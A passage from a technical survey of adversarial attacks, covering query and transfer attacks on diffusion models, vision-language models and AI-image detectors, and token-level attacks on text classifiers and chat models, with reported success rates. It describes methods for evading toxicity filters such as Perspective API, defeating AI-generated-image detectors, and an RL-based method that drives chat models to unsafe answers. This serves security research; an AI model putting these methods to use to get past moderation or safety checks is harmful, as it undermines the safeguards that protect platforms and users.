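The output objective is slow because every step needs a full reconstruction.

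The classifier objective shows why success needs a careful definition. On MNIST, it made the added classifier output the target digit almost every time, but the decoder often produced something else. When the target was a 4, most reconstructions looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues never found a setting that worked on SVHN, so the small perturbations in that row are little evidence that the attack is effective.

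On SVHN, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros with the latent objective, compared with about 5 with the output objective. But on photographs of faces, the output objective did slightly better. The perturbations were much larger than those in most attacks on classifiers. A distance of 2.96 on MNIST means that each pixel value typically changed by 27 out of 255.

### The same goal without gradients

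An attacker without the weights can't use the latent objective, because a service normally returns only the finished output. But the attacker can compute $s(x')$ from that output on their own computer and use it in place of a confidence score, so score-based attacks such as NES and Square apply unchanged.

A threshold $\tau$ turns the similarity score into a yes-or-no test, which is all the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump need. For an autoencoder or a captioning model, the attacker can start from the target image itself, whose output already passes. The final image lies right at the threshold, where its output is only just similar enough, so the attacker should set $\tau$ a little higher than necessary.

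No published study seems to have tested the Boundary Attack or AdvGAN directly on a generative model. We can't infer from their results on classifiers how many queries either attack would need on such a model, because a similarity threshold may produce a much less regular boundary than a class label does.

Each query also costs more if the target is a diffusion model. A classifier answers after one forward pass, but a diffusion model runs its network once for every denoising step. Its output usually depends on random noise as well, so the attacker may have to average several outputs for the same image. With $q$ candidate images, $m$ outputs for each and $K$ denoising steps, the attack takes

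$$q\times m\times K$$

passes through the network. If $q$ is 10,000, $m$ is 10 and $K$ is 20, that is 2 million passes, compared with 10,000 for a classifier. The attacker has to request 100,000 pictures, which would cost $4,000 at an assumed price of four cents each.

Randomness is especially harmful to a label-only attack. Near the threshold, the same image may pass on one attempt and fail on the next, and the Boundary Attack did badly on MNIST when just 5% of the answers were random. The attacker could require a certain pass rate instead, but measuring it takes many queries. Even with 25 outputs per candidate, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the service allows it, fixing the random seed removes the noise, but the perturbation may then work only with that seed.

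A white-box attacker must also compute the denoising steps, because the gradient has to flow back through them, but needs far fewer runs of the model. Gradients are therefore even more valuable here than in attacks on classifiers.

*DiffZOO* (2024) attacks text-to-image models by estimating gradients from queries, but it changes the prompt rather than pixels.

### Perturbations that protect photographs

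Some people add adversarial perturbations to their own pictures to stop others from misusing them. PhotoGuard, from 2023, is meant to protect photographs from editing by diffusion models, and Glaze, from the same year, is meant to protect artists from imitation of their style. As *MIRAGE* (2026) describes it, PhotoGuard looks for a small $\delta$ that spoils the editor's output, for example by turning it completely black:

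$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|F(x+\delta)-o_t\big\| .$$

This requires the gradient of the editor $F$, so PhotoGuard can directly protect a photograph only from an editor whose weights are available.

Researchers disagree on whether the protection carries over to other editors. According to *MIRAGE*, these perturbations don't transfer from one diffusion model to another, and even versions designed to transfer are ineffective against commercial editors. *BlurGuard* (2025), however, reports that its perturbations, computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, still had an effect on two newer diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. With an L-infinity budget of 16/255, they also worked on SimSwap, a GAN-based face-swapping program.

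The two findings conflict less than they appear to. *BlurGuard* mainly claims to transfer better than PhotoGuard, which is a weak claim if PhotoGuard barely transfers. It also tests models with public weights, while *MIRAGE* tests commercial systems. The commercial results are probably more relevant to someone who wants to protect a photograph today, since *MIRAGE* points out that most of the powerful editors are available only through an online service.

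Transfer is also harder for someone protecting a picture than for an ordinary attacker. An attacker can choose one target and try again after a failure, but a photographer publishes the picture once, and anyone can later edit it with a model that didn't exist at the time.

*Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) found that adding a protective perturbation to an image sometimes led to edits that followed the prompt more closely. A test that checks only whether the perturbation changed the output could count such an edit as successful protection.

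### Transfer followed by queries

Attacking vision-language models without their weights is easier partly because many of them process images in similar ways. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, combined a transfer attack with a score-based one, aiming to make a model describe a photograph with a sentence the attacker chose.

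1. Generate a picture of the target sentence with a text-to-image model.
2. Run 100 steps of PGD on a substitute image encoder, such as the one in CLIP, to bring the photograph's features close to those of the generated picture.
3. Send the result to the target, and use a text encoder to measure how similar its answer is to the target sentence.
4. Estimate the gradient of that similarity from 100 randomly perturbed copies, take a step, and repeat. Eight steps take about 800 queries.

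The perturbation limit was 8/255. The table shows the average similarity between the model's answer and the target sentence:

| Target model | Original photograph | Transfer only | Transfer and queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
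| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Unrelated sentences score about 0.4 on this scale, so LLaVA's 0.542 is a modest gain. Nearly all of the improvement on LLaVA and Img2Prompt came from the queries rather than the transfer attack.

Some of that improvement may be an artefact of the measurement. The query stage raises similarity measured by a text encoder, and Zhao and colleagues also evaluate the answers with text encoders from the CLIP family. They report no success rate for this test, so it is hard to tell how often the answer had the intended meaning.

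### Asking the model which image is better

Commercial vision-language models often return text without confidence scores. An attacker can ask the model how confident it is, but *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that the answers were mostly 0, 5 or 95 out of 100, which is too coarse to reveal small progress in an attack.

The models were much better at comparing two images. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the Square Attack, but showed the target the current image and the candidate, and asked which was less likely to contain a given object, such as a dog. The attack keeps the candidate if the model chooses it. This gives an attacker who sees only text output some of the information that a score would provide, without requiring a substitute model.

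They tested the method on 57 ImageNet photographs with 1,000 queries per image and a generous L-infinity budget of 32/255. An attack succeeded if the model denied that the image contained the original object. They also tried a transfer attack computed on three CLIP models, both alone and as a starting point for the queries. These are the success rates for six of the ten models:

| Target model | Queries only | Transfer only | Transfer and queries |
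|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 28.1% | 63.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% |

The transfer attack did better than queries alone on all of the ten models except Claude Haiku 3.5. Adding queries to the transfer attack helped most where transfer was weak. On Claude Opus 4, the combination succeeded on 37 of the 57 images, compared with 18 for transfer alone.

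Zhang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's models use an image encoder very similar to the public CLIP models, which would explain why the transfer attack worked so well on them. They also argue that larger models are easier to attack with queries because they compare images more reliably. The three Qwen models support this, with success rates of 5.3%, 21.0% and 47.4% from smallest to largest. But the pattern isn't general, since the results for the two Llama models differ by only one image, and the small Claude Haiku 3.5 was easier to attack than Claude Opus 4.

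### Commercial models in 2026

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) gives the most direct comparison of transfer-based and query-based attacks on recent commercial models. It introduces VISTA, an attack that uses a model's answers to decide which parts of the image to change.

1. Cover random parts of the photograph, ask a probing model about what remains, and record how much its answers change.
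2. Rank the regions by their influence on the answers.
3. Run 300 gradient steps on eight public image encoders, allowing larger changes in the regions that matter most.

VISTA-Victim probes the target itself with 121 queries per image. VISTA-Proxy instead probes the open model Qwen3-VL and sends nothing to the target before the final attempt. Both versions get all their gradients from the attacker's own encoders.

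The test used 100 pairs of photographs and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The attack had to make the target describe the first photograph as if it were the second:

| Attack | Queries to the target | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' attack with queries | about 800 | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| AnyAttack | 0 | 5% | 31% | 8% |
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
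| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA-Victim | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

AnyAttack is the most similar of these attacks to AdvGAN because it also trains a network to output the perturbation directly, as *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) explains. On GPT-5 and Gemini, it did far worse than M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which optimise each image separately.

Queries made little difference on GPT-5 and Gemini, where VISTA-Victim succeeded on only one more image than the best attack without queries. On Claude, removing the probing stage cut VISTA-Victim's success rate from 70% to 19%, so information about where to place the perturbation clearly helped. But most of that information didn't have to come from Claude, since VISTA-Proxy reached 64% by probing Qwen3-VL.

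These percentages depend on a lenient definition of success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy required a similarity of only 0.3 between the model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the target photograph. Against GPT-5, 91% of the descriptions produced by VISTA-Victim contained at least one of three keywords for the target photograph, but only 22% contained all three. Many of the successes were therefore partial matches. (People did agree with the automatic judgement in 93.7% of 300 cases, so the scoring itself seems consistent.)

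Newer models remain vulnerable to attacks that send no queries. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested M-Attack-V2, a successor to M-Attack, on 1,000 pairs with the same budget of 16/255. It succeeded on 53% of pairs against GPT-6 Astra, 52% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% against GPT-6 Luna, while earlier attacks reached at most 36%. Its success rate was at least 98% against Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

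The choice of substitutes accounts for part of this. Adding two models from outside the CLIP family raised M-Attack-V2's success rates on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports another transfer attack that averaged 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 21.5 points more than the strongest earlier method. Transfer attacks are still improving quickly, so a low success rate on a model may only mean that the attacker used the wrong substitutes.

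### A closed detector built on open parts

Detectors of AI-generated images give an even clearer example of a closed system that attackers can approach with gradients. Many image generators are latent diffusion models, which create a compressed image and then use an autoencoder's decoder to turn it into pixels. Some detectors take advantage of this by passing a suspicious image through the same autoencoder and measuring the reconstruction error:

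$$\Delta(x)=d\big(x,\,D(E(x))\big).$$

The distance $d$ is usually LPIPS. The autoencoder tends to reproduce images from its own generator more accurately than real photographs, so a low error suggests that the image is artificial. The detector needs no training and has no classifier of its own.

An operator can keep the detector's code and threshold secret and refuse all test queries. But the autoencoders of open generators such as Stable Diffusion and Flux are public, and they are differentiable. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, used 20 steps of PGD to make generated images harder to reconstruct. One version of the attack directly increases the reconstruction error. The other pushes the latent vector away from its original position:

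$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|E(x+\eta)-E(x)\|_2 .$$

Kos and colleagues had tried a similar untargeted attack in 2017, but it usually failed to produce a reasonable image. The latent distance can grow without limit, so it soon outweighs the penalty on the perturbation. Setting a fixed limit on the perturbation's norm solves this problem.

Demchenko and colleagues tested three detectors on 300 generated and 100 real images. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random generated image as more suspicious than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below with a perturbation budget of only 3/255 or 4/255. The attacker sent no queries to any detector, and the same altered images worked on all three.

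The attacker doesn't need to know which autoencoder the detector uses. Perturbations computed on the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Flux also weakened detectors that used either of the other two. JPEG compression and blurring gave little protection. Very mild compression helped the detectors slightly, but stronger compression also made it harder to recognise unaltered generated images.

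A detector that is an ordinary trained classifier doesn't expose its gradients in this way, but it can still be attacked. Demchenko and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which a transfer attack from a substitute classifier lowered such a detector's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.22.

The attack on reconstruction may be less effective if the image comes from a proprietary generator, because the attacker lacks the matching autoencoder and has to rely on transfer. One of the three detectors, RDD, can also check how well the diffusion network itself handles the compressed image. This check became more reliable as the perturbation grew. It noticeably weakened the latent version of the attack but helped much less against the version that directly increases the reconstruction error.

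## Attacks on text models

An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but can't make such a small change to a word. A language model processes text as tokens, which are characters, words or parts of words from a fixed list, and the attacker can only swap one token for another. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers, but it describes the effect of tiny shifts in the embedding that no real text can produce.

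### Why the gradient helps less

Suppose a swap replaces a token that has embedding $e$ with one that has embedding $e'$. The usual estimate of how much the loss changes is

$$L(e')-L(e)\;\approx\;(e'-e)^\top\,\nabla_e L .$$

One backward pass gives the gradient at every position in the text, so the attacker can estimate the effect of every possible token swap at once. But the estimate assumes that the loss has a constant slope between the original token's embedding $e$ and the replacement's embedding $e'$, so it can be inaccurate when the two are far apart.

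In a toy case, each embedding is a single number, the loss is $L(e)=e-e^2$, and the current token is at $e=0$. The slope there is 1. The attacker wants to raise the loss and can choose between two replacements:

| Replacement | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| $e=0.2$ | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| $e=1$ | 1 | 0 |

The gradient ranks the useless swap first. Two forward passes, one for each candidate, find the better swap without any gradient.

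The error in this example is $e^2$, the square of the distance. An image attacker who moved by 4/255 would predict the gain to within 1.6%. They could then recompute the slope and continue in small steps until the loss peaked at $e=0.5$. The text attacker can't stop there, because no token has that embedding. Choosing the nearest real token afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem, since that token may still be far away.

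*Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) gives examples of predicted and actual changes in a sentiment classifier's loss after word swaps meant to lower it. In one case, the loss fell from 0.4457 to 0.0782, about 300 times the predicted fall of 0.0012. In another, the actual fall was 11 times the prediction. The predictions usually got the direction right. Errors that vary this much can easily put swaps within one sentence in the wrong order, though these cases don't show how often that happens.

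### HotFlip: changing one character at a time

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this estimate to attack a classifier that processes text character by character. They represent each character as a vector with a 1 at its place in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else. The estimated gain from changing character $a$ at position $i$ to character $b$ is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} .$$

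To make several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising versions of the text after each change. For $r$ changes, it needs about $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Checking every possible change directly would take about $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is now the length of the text and $|V|$ the size of the alphabet. For a 200-character text, a 96-character alphabet, ten versions and 20 changes, direct checking would take about 3.84 million forward passes, while HotFlip needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes.

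HotFlip attacked a network that sorted news articles into four topics. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a sentence about Soweto's 100th birthday switched the label from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%). HotFlip succeeded on 98.16% of the test articles. In a separate test that also allowed it to insert and delete characters, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. People classified the altered articles nearly as accurately as the originals (85.7% against 87.5%), so the changes rarely hid the meaning.

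Ebrahimi and colleagues also used HotFlip's examples for adversarial training, which cut the attack's success rate to 69.3%. Training with noise added to the character embeddings cut it only to 87.4%. Part of the difference may arise because the network trained on HotFlip's examples was tested on the same kind of change. The noise also produces embeddings that match no real character, so it may prepare a network for inputs it will never receive.

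Word-level attacks were much harder, because changing "good" to "bad" also changes what a film review means. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. With one or two swaps, they found adversarial examples for only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

### Searching without gradients

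A score-based attacker can find the influential words by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the correct label's score falls. The attacker then tries replacements for the most influential words and keeps those that lower the score. Two well-known attacks of this kind, TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, differ mainly in how they find replacements. TextFooler looks for words with similar meanings, while BERT-ATTACK uses a language model to find words that fit the context.

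These attacks need fewer queries than early image attacks did. On short sentences, TextFooler averaged 60 to 86 queries and BERT-ATTACK 16 to 24, whereas ZOO needed 256 for a single round of updates. Text attacks have fewer options to search because the requirement to preserve meaning rules out most changes. If a sentence has 20 words and each has 40 acceptable replacements, there are only 800 possible single swaps, and an attacker could test them all. The gradient saves the most work when there are many possible changes, so it saves less on text than on images.

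Ranking words by deletion takes one query per word before the attacker tries any replacement. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) found that ranking words by gradient, or even at random, was therefore more successful than ranking by deletion when few queries were allowed. Slower searches that test many combinations usually did better with more queries, so the best method depends on how many queries the attacker can make.

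Attackers can also use the gradient to shortlist candidates and then check them directly. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this as combining the speed of the gradient estimate with the accuracy of direct checking. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) trains a substitute model to imitate a translation system, uses the substitute's gradients to pick the 50 most promising tokens for each position, and tests them with forward passes.

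### A network that imitates HotFlip

*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to output changes to the text directly, much as AdvGAN does for images. It attacked classifiers that detect toxic comments.

1. Train a toxicity classifier on comments from Wikipedia discussions, so that its weights are available.
2. Run HotFlip against that classifier on 13,815 toxic comments, and record each character it changes.
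3. Train a second network to predict, from the current text alone, which character HotFlip would change and what it would change it to.

Unlike AdvGAN's generator, this network learns by copying recorded changes, so it could in principle imitate an attack that used no gradients. HotFlip uses gradients from the attacker's own classifier.

The table shows the average number of changes needed to fool that classifier and the time per comment relative to the imitating network. HotFlip+ uses the gradient to discard weak candidates and then checks many of the others with forward passes.

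| Attack | Characters changed | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating network | 5.05 | 1 |
| HotFlip, 5 versions kept | 4.6 | 19 |
| HotFlip, 10 versions kept | 4.5 | 39 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 108 |
| Random changes | 56.0 | – |

The network is 19 to 39 times faster than ordinary HotFlip and needs only slightly more changes. Gil and colleagues designed HotFlip+ because the gradient estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct". HotFlip+ needs the fewest changes, which suggests that the estimate alone often misses the best one.

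These times exclude preparation. The fastest network learned from HotFlip+, which first had to process the training comments. Compared with using HotFlip+ directly, the network saves time only after roughly 14,000 comments, or more if its own training time is counted.

Gil and colleagues then attacked Google's Perspective API, a commercial service that scores how toxic a comment is. They altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer labeled them toxic, which took five changes on average, and sent the results to Perspective. The average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and the label changed for 42% of the comments. That 42% includes comments relabeled "uncertain" (scores between 0.3 and 0.7), so fewer may have passed as harmless.

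In a separate test, people judged 87.6% of altered toxic comments to be toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones, so the meaning survived the changes. Gil and colleagues didn't send Perspective any comments altered by HotFlip itself or by random typing errors, so the 42% shows that the service was vulnerable but doesn't measure how much the trained network contributed.

### RL-ATTACK on language inference

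*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a network that proposes replacement tokens. The network starts as BERT, an older language model, and training changes only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. Training rewards the network when its replacements lower the target's confidence in the correct label. Like RIBA on images, the attack computes gradients only for the attacker's own network and needs only scores from the target.

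The first task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, replacing a full stop with the letter "g" changed the model's answer from "entailment" (92% confidence) to "neutral" (58%).

To attack a sentence, RL-ATTACK deletes each token in turn to find the three most influential ones, then tries up to 40 proposals for each. The targets were BERT classifiers for two collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and MNLI. MNLI has two test sets, "matched" and "mismatched". Each cell gives the accuracy left after the attack, the average number of queries and the similarity to the original text, where 1 means the same meaning:

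| Attack | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.03% / 13 / 0.65 | 0.90% / 15 / 0.70 | 0.80% / 16 / 0.73 |
| Same network, untrained | 5.73% / 18 / 0.60 | 3.00% / 14 / 0.58 | 2.10% / 32 / 0.63 |
| TextFooler | 4.00% / 60 / 0.45 | 9.60% / 78 / 0.57 | 8.3% / 86 / 0.58 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 5.73% / 16 / 0.40 | 7.90% / 19 / 0.55 | 7.00% / 24 / 0.53 |
| SSPAttack (labels only) | 1.30% / 1,000 / 0.54 | 2.90% / 1,000 / 0.64 | 1.70% / 1,000 / 0.65 |

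RL-ATTACK reduces accuracy to about 2% or less with fewer than 20 queries on average. Most of this drop comes from the search and what BERT had already learned about language, since the untrained network already reduces accuracy to between 2% and 6%. Training lowers it somewhat further.

The query counts also exclude training, although in this test Chen and colleagues trained against the same classifiers that they later attacked. Someone attacking a paid service this way would have to pay for the training queries too. Chen and colleagues argue that training queries matter little, but their argument assumes that the attacker trains offline against cheap models.

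The 1,000 queries for the label-only attack aren't directly comparable either. Chen and colleagues list four label-only attacks, and on each test set, all four leave the model with the same accuracy. This is probably because they start, like the Boundary Attack, from a text that the model already gets wrong, and use their queries to make it more like the original. If so, the remaining accuracy is the share of sentences for which the attacks found no starting text.

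RL-ATTACK's higher similarity probably comes from changing so few tokens. The reward can include a term for preserving meaning, but Chen and colleagues gave that term a weight of zero in the final version. High similarity doesn't guarantee that the correct answer is unchanged, since adding or removing a "not" can reverse the relation between two sentences while leaving nearly every word in place. Chen and colleagues didn't have people check the altered sentences and didn't require correct grammar.

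### RL-ATTACK on question answering

The second task used three chat models: Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5.4-mini. An attack counted as successful if an automatic judge rated the model's answer unsafe. Pairing each model with each of two judges gives six settings.

RL-ATTACK left a smaller share of safe answers than PAIR, an established black-box optimisation method, in four of the six. It used fewer queries in all six, averaging 17 to 34 compared with PAIR's 29 to 57. Its requests also stayed much closer to the originals. Their similarity never fell below 0.96, while PAIR's requests never scored above 0.60.

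RL-ATTACK came out ahead under both judges only on Llama 2. On GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5.4-mini, it was ahead under one judge and behind under the other. Training helped in every setting, but in five of the six the improvement over the untrained network was about five percentage points or less, with standard errors of roughly three to four points.

### Do gradients help with language models?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) calls current gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable". *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that on one small model, Qwen3-4B, choosing tokens at random worked about as well as using the gradient to choose them.

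In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 30% of the tokens in each passage of ordinary encyclopedia text and measured the average loss of GPT-2, an early language model, on the altered text. A higher loss means the model predicts the text less well.

| Replacement tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Random | 8.52 |
| The gradient's top choice | 8.91 |
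| Best of the gradient's top 50, checked by forward pass | 11.03 |
| Best of the gradient's top 100, checked by forward pass | 11.65 |

The token ranked highest by the gradient does only slightly better than a random one, and most of the further gain comes from checking more candidates. The attack keeps a token only if it raises the loss, so the number of replacements can differ between rows and the comparison isn't exact.

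Chan and colleagues found that the attack with 50 candidates beat random replacement on all six models they tested, four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. But this compares the best of 50 tokens with a single random draw. They didn't compare the attack with the best of 50 random tokens, which would show how much the gradient adds.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from interpretability research rather than an attack. The researchers looked for text that strongly activates particular internal features of the model Gemma 2 2B. For a given position, they took the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked highest, tried a sample of them and recorded which ones helped. A token near the top of this ranking was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, but when it did help, it tended to help more. The gradient also undervalued some useful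 tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

A noisy ranking can therefore still be useful. A gradient-guided search beat a gradient-free one on 56.4% of 486 features. The gradient-guided search did better on features from the model's early layers, and the gradient-free search did better on those from its last layers. ADAPT, which combines the two, beat the gradient-guided search on 70.4% of features and the gradient-free search on 84.0%.

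These experiments cover only a few models, most of them small, and gradients may be more or less useful on larger ones. A poor result may also be due more to how a method uses the gradient than to the gradient itself, and such methods have improved before. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) reports an attack that cut one model's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5% while preserving the original meaning better than an earlier attack. *TextGrad* (2022) adapts PGD to text, with a loss like Carlini and Wagner's and a penalty for text that doesn't read naturally. Both papers predate today's large chat models, so it is still unclear whether similar improvements would make gradients reliable on those models.
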